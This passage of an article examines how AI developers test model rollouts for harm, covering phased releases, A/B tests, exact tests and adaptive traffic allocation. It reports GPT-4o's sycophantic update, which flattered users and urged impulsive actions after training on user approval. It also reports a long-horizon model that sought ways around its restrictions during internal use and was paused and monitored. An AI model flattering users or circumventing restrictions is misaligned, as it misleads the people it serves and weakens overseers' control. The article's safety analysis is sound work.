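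Other developers describe similar steps in less detail. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company deploys to small canary groups first. Microsoft's *Operate a responsible generative AI solution* advises developers to start with a restricted group of users and to have a rollback plan. Microsoft also released its own Copilot Health in phases. Google (2026) describes a process that includes monitoring and remediation after launch.

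Some phased releases give access by customer type rather than at random. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI started one in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days. This order gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, but it can't support a comparison of harm rates, because a company's security team asks for different things than a typical ChatGPT user. OpenAI claimed that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol on adversarial tests and on challenging requests drawn from real traffic, but neither measures how often ordinary use leads to harm.

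Random assignment also depends on the system that delivers it. On August 5, 2025, a bug at Anthropic began sending 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. A routine load-balancing change then raised the share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. If a bug like this affected one version more than the other during a rollout, an exact test would attribute the resulting harm to the version instead of the bug.

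### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In OpenAI's best-documented failure, an A/B test measured the wrong outcome. An update to GPT-4o made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The test covered thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, and on these measures the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations before launch tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

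The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took longer to recognize the harm than to complete the rollout. More stages would not have helped unless each one lasted long enough for the problem to show.

A better significance test wouldn't have helped either. With thumbs-down feedback as the measure of harm, an exact test might well have certified the update, and an allocation rule that followed the feedback would have sent it more traffic. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards, and it believes this helped make the model more agreeable. A measure that a developer has trained the model to improve is a poor choice for the test, because the model may have learned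 to please users without becoming safer.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or personality issues, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to improve its A/B tests and try an opt-in "alpha" phase.

### Counting harms in A/B tests

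OpenAI has since measured some harms directly in A/B tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. These figures came from a random sample of responses in early tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares the new models with their predecessors on conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The company warned that its estimates had wide error bars because undesired responses were extremely rare and the tests were relatively small. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 Instant and kept measuring, although the model seemed to do slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, with low statistical confidence.

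GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in offline evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the company "did not observe an increase" in undesirable self-harm responses during online experiments, but gives no sample size. Suppose the old version's rate was 3.7 per 100,000, the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, and each version served 100,000 conversations. An exact one-sided test at the 5% level would then detect a doubling of that rate only about one time in five. Failing to see an increase in a test of that size is very weak evidence of safety. OpenAI said it would investigate why the online and offline results disagreed.

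### Pausing a model inside the company

A developer can also limit a release to its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on a task for hours or days. During limited, monitored internal use, the model sometimes looked for a way around a restriction where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI paused access because its evaluations before deployment had not caught this behavior.

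The company then turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

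Developers don't need a significance test to pause a model after incidents like these, but showing that the repaired system is safe is harder. If nothing goes wrong in $n$ independent sessions, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so a thousand clean sessions are still compatible with one serious failure every 333 sessions. The replays are useful evidence too, but OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always attempt the same misaligned action again.

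### No published rule moves traffic on harm rates

The router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 is the closest thing to a published adaptive rule in ChatGPT. It picks a model for each request, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. In 2025 OpenAI also used it to send conversations with signs of acute distress to models that handled them better. The router responds to what a conversation is about, and its published training signals don't include the models' harm rates.

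Harm data do affect traffic in other ways. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that in June 2025 it rolled back a version of o4-mini within a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The GPT-5.1 addendum mentions routing users to "specific safer models" as a possible response to harm rates measured after launch. The rollback made traffic depend on earlier outcomes, and the routing could do the same, but OpenAI has not published a threshold, a formula for the split or an error rate for either.

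No AI developer appears to have published a rule for dividing traffic between model versions by their harm rates, or the error rate of a safety claim based on such a rule. Exact tests for these rollouts are therefore a proposal based on clinical trial methods and software practice, and their performance in a live model release is unknown.

### What the developer has to fix before launch

A plan for the proposal could look like this:

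| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | Each model with its system prompt, tools, filters and settings, all frozen |
| Harm | A response that a frozen grader labels as encouraging self-harm |
| Unit and reporting window | One outcome per user, covering seven days from first exposure |
| Allocation rule | An even split in week 1, then 30%, 50% or 70% on the new version, updated weekly from matured outcomes by a written formula |
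| Statistic | Harms expected on the new version in each week, given its share, minus harms observed |
| Stopping plan | One test after the last window closes; a rollback at any time, which is final |
| Error level | 5%, one-sided, against the null hypothesis that the new version is no safer |

The first row is hard to satisfy because a product's behavior can change without a new model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three separate changes in its coding tool, none of which was a new model: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that deleted its earlier reasoning, and a system prompt that limited the length of its answers. Each affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic now promises gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which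 a change stays under observation before it spreads, for anything that might make the model less capable. A certificate for a model would provide little assurance about the product if such settings could change the next day.

The harm definition also has to fit the product. When an agent works for days, each action may look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would have refused, so the grader needs the whole session. If human reviewers will confirm the labels, the plan has to say which conversations they may read. Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find the 2025 bugs.

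A written plan matters because developers are tempted to revise their choices. Suppose the two versions are equally harmful, and the developer tries three definitions of harm and reports the result that most favours the new version. If the three results are independent, the chance of a false certification rises from 5% to 14%. An outsider can rule this out only if someone other than the developer holds a dated copy of the plan and the allocation code.

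### Several kinds of harm

The right correction for testing many harms depends on what the developer wants to claim. For example, a developer might run 20 tests at the 5% level, one for each category that Williams and colleagues tracked.

A claim that the new version is safer in every category needs no correction for multiple testing. If the claim is false, the new version is no safer in at least one category, and the test for that category passes at most 5% of the time. All 20 tests therefore pass together at most 5% of the time. But the claim is hard to establish. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, all 20 pass only 1.2% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires 98.9% power in each category and about two and a half times as much traffic.

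If a pass in any one category is enough, the problem reverses. When the versions are equally harmful in all 20 categories and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Statisticians call the probability of at least one type I error the *familywise error rate*. A Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by testing each category at 0.25%, which takes roughly twice the traffic for the same power. The developer can instead rank the categories in advance and test each in order at 5%, stopping at the first one that fails. The developer can then make a false claim only if the first category on the list where the new version is no safer passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

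A more realistic claim combines the two ideas and states that the new version is safer on one named harm and not worse by more than a stated margin on the other 19. Every part has to pass, so each can be tested at the full 5% significance level.

Suppose a developer shifts traffic between versions based on self-harm reports but also wants to test for extremism. If the versions differ on self-harm, and the same users tend to encounter both harms, later traffic splits depend on the unknown self-harm difference, which the path coefficients for extremism leave out. The always-valid score avoids this problem because it uses only the actual assignment probabilities, whichever harm determined them. The developer can therefore run a separate score for every harm category.

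### One release after another

Developers release new versions every few months, and the risk of a false safety certificate grows with each test. If a developer tests ten versions that are no safer than their predecessors, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 40%. The same calculation applies to a developer who adjusts a failed candidate and retests it until it passes. One remedy is to test the first attempt at the 2.5% level and halve the level with each new attempt, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

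Margins accumulate too. Suppose every release may be up to 10% more harmful than the one before. After ten releases, the harm rate could be

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

times the original, although every release passed its test honestly.

Old versions don't stay in service for long, so the obvious solution of comparing every new version with the same old one is hard to carry out. OpenAI published the GPT-5.1 addendum on November 12, 2025, and withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026. To make the comparison, the developer would have to keep serving an outdated model to a small random group of users, few of whom would welcome it.

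Dividing the margin between releases preserves the guarantee but requires many more harm reports. To limit the total increase to 10% over ten releases, each may add slightly less than 1%. If traffic is split evenly between two equally harmful versions, showing with 80% power that the increase is below 10% takes about 2,700 harm reports. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 270,000. To avoid needing so many reports, a developer could instead require an actual improvement every few releases, or rerun a fixed set of offline tests on the original model, although offline tests can disagree with real use, as they did for GPT-5.3 Instant.

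### Whether to shift traffic at all

The reason to shift traffic is that fewer people get the worse version. In the surgery example that Zetterstrom and colleagues used, Thompson sampling put 87% of 121 patients on the better treatment and reduced failures to 15, from 24 under an even split. But the power of Fisher's test dropped from 88.5% to 60.6%. Some designs lose little power. In another of their examples, which measured the time until an event, a rule that adapted slowly at first still put 80% of patients on the better treatment, and the best test had 86.6% power, compared with 87.2% for an even split.

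Critics answer that a rule can send more traffic to the worse option. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients with success rates of 35% and 25%. With Thompson sampling, the worse treatment got over 20 more patients than the better one in 14% of trials. Assigning patients by coin flip did the same in 7% of trials, so some of the risk is chance. A gentler rule reduced the share to 0.3% but gave up most of the benefit. It averaged 61 successes, compared with 65 for Thompson sampling and 60 for coin flips.

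A more basic objection is that, for rare harms, an even split already reaches a given level of power with almost the fewest possible harms. The rule that minimizes failures for a given level of power assigns treatments in proportion to the square roots of their success rates. If the old version harms 35 in 100,000 users and the new one half as many, both success rates are almost 100%, and the new version's ideal share is 50.002%. Neyman allocation would give 59% of users to the old, more harmful version.

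Shifting traffic can therefore reduce harm to users only by delaying the test result. At these harm rates, an even split needs 212,000 conversations, which will include about 56 harms. A split with 90% of traffic on the new version needs 529,000, which will include about 102. If the developer instead used the even split, passed the test and then moved everyone to the new version, the same 529,000 conversations would include about 111 harms. The uneven split prevents about nine harms, but the developer must serve two and a half times as many conversations before getting the certificate.

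An adaptive rollout also needs an analysis that corrects for changes in user behaviour and software. Changing the allocation is simpler in software than in medicine. Robertson and colleagues report that British trial units typically outsource randomization to companies that charge for every new allocation ratio as a change to the trial. A developer can change a traffic split in seconds, but a routing change can also go wrong unnoticed, as happened with the Anthropic bug.

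The main alternative is a fixed even split among a limited group of users, with a rule for stopping early once the evidence is strong. Stopping early protects users, and the design keeps the analysis simple. Thall, a long-standing critic of adaptive allocation, advises trialists to "Just Say No" to it and prefers this kind of design. Robertson and colleagues say it is still unclear how adaptive allocation compares with well-chosen stopping designs, since most studies compare it with an even split that can't stop early. They also see little scope for adaptive allocation to do better on every measure when there are only two treatments, but more when there are several.

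I think this favours the fixed split with a stopping rule for most rollouts that compare two versions on a rare harm. Adaptive allocation looks more promising when a developer tests several candidates at once on a fairly common harm that a grader can label immediately. The developer can then drop the bad candidates quickly and use their traffic to compare the good ones.

### Minimizing expected harm instead

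A developer might object that the aim is to harm fewer people, not to keep a type I error rate below 5%. Suppose after a rollout there is an 80% chance that the new version halves a harm rate of 35 per 100,000 conversations and a 20% chance that it raises it by half. The new version's expected harm rate is then 24.5 per 100,000. The evidence may well not be significant at the 5% level, but keeping the old version for another 100 million conversations would cause 10,500 more harms on average than switching to the new one.

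This argument seems right to me for deciding which version to serve, since a developer choosing between two versions should generally serve the one with the lower expected harm, including harms the test didn't measure. But a safety claim has to convince people who may not share the developer's assumptions. The 80% depends on what the developer believed before the rollout, and the developer has an interest in the result. The error rate of an exact test doesn't depend on anyone's prior beliefs, so a sceptical regulator can check it. The developer can launch a version based on its expected harm and wait to call it "safer" until it passes the test.

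The chance that a certificate is wrong can be much higher than the test's error rate. If only one candidate in ten is safer, a test with 80% power and a 5% error rate would certify 80 safer candidates out of 1,000 and up to 45 that are not safer, so up to 36% of the certificates would be false. Readers need some idea of how often the developer's new versions are improvements to judge how far to trust a certificate.

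Minimizing expected harm doesn't necessarily favour shifting traffic either. Robertson and colleagues discuss the *patient horizon*, meaning everyone whose treatment will depend on the result, inside the trial or outside it. For a popular chat model, almost all of these people come after the rollout. In the example with 212,000 conversations, an even split causes about 19 more harms than giving everyone the safer version from the start. Choosing the wrong version for the next 100 million conversations causes 17,500 more. The even split therefore reduces expected harm overall if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. The case for shifting traffic is stronger for a specialized model that will have only a few hundred thousand conversations before it is replaced, because most of the people it could harm would be in the rollout itself.
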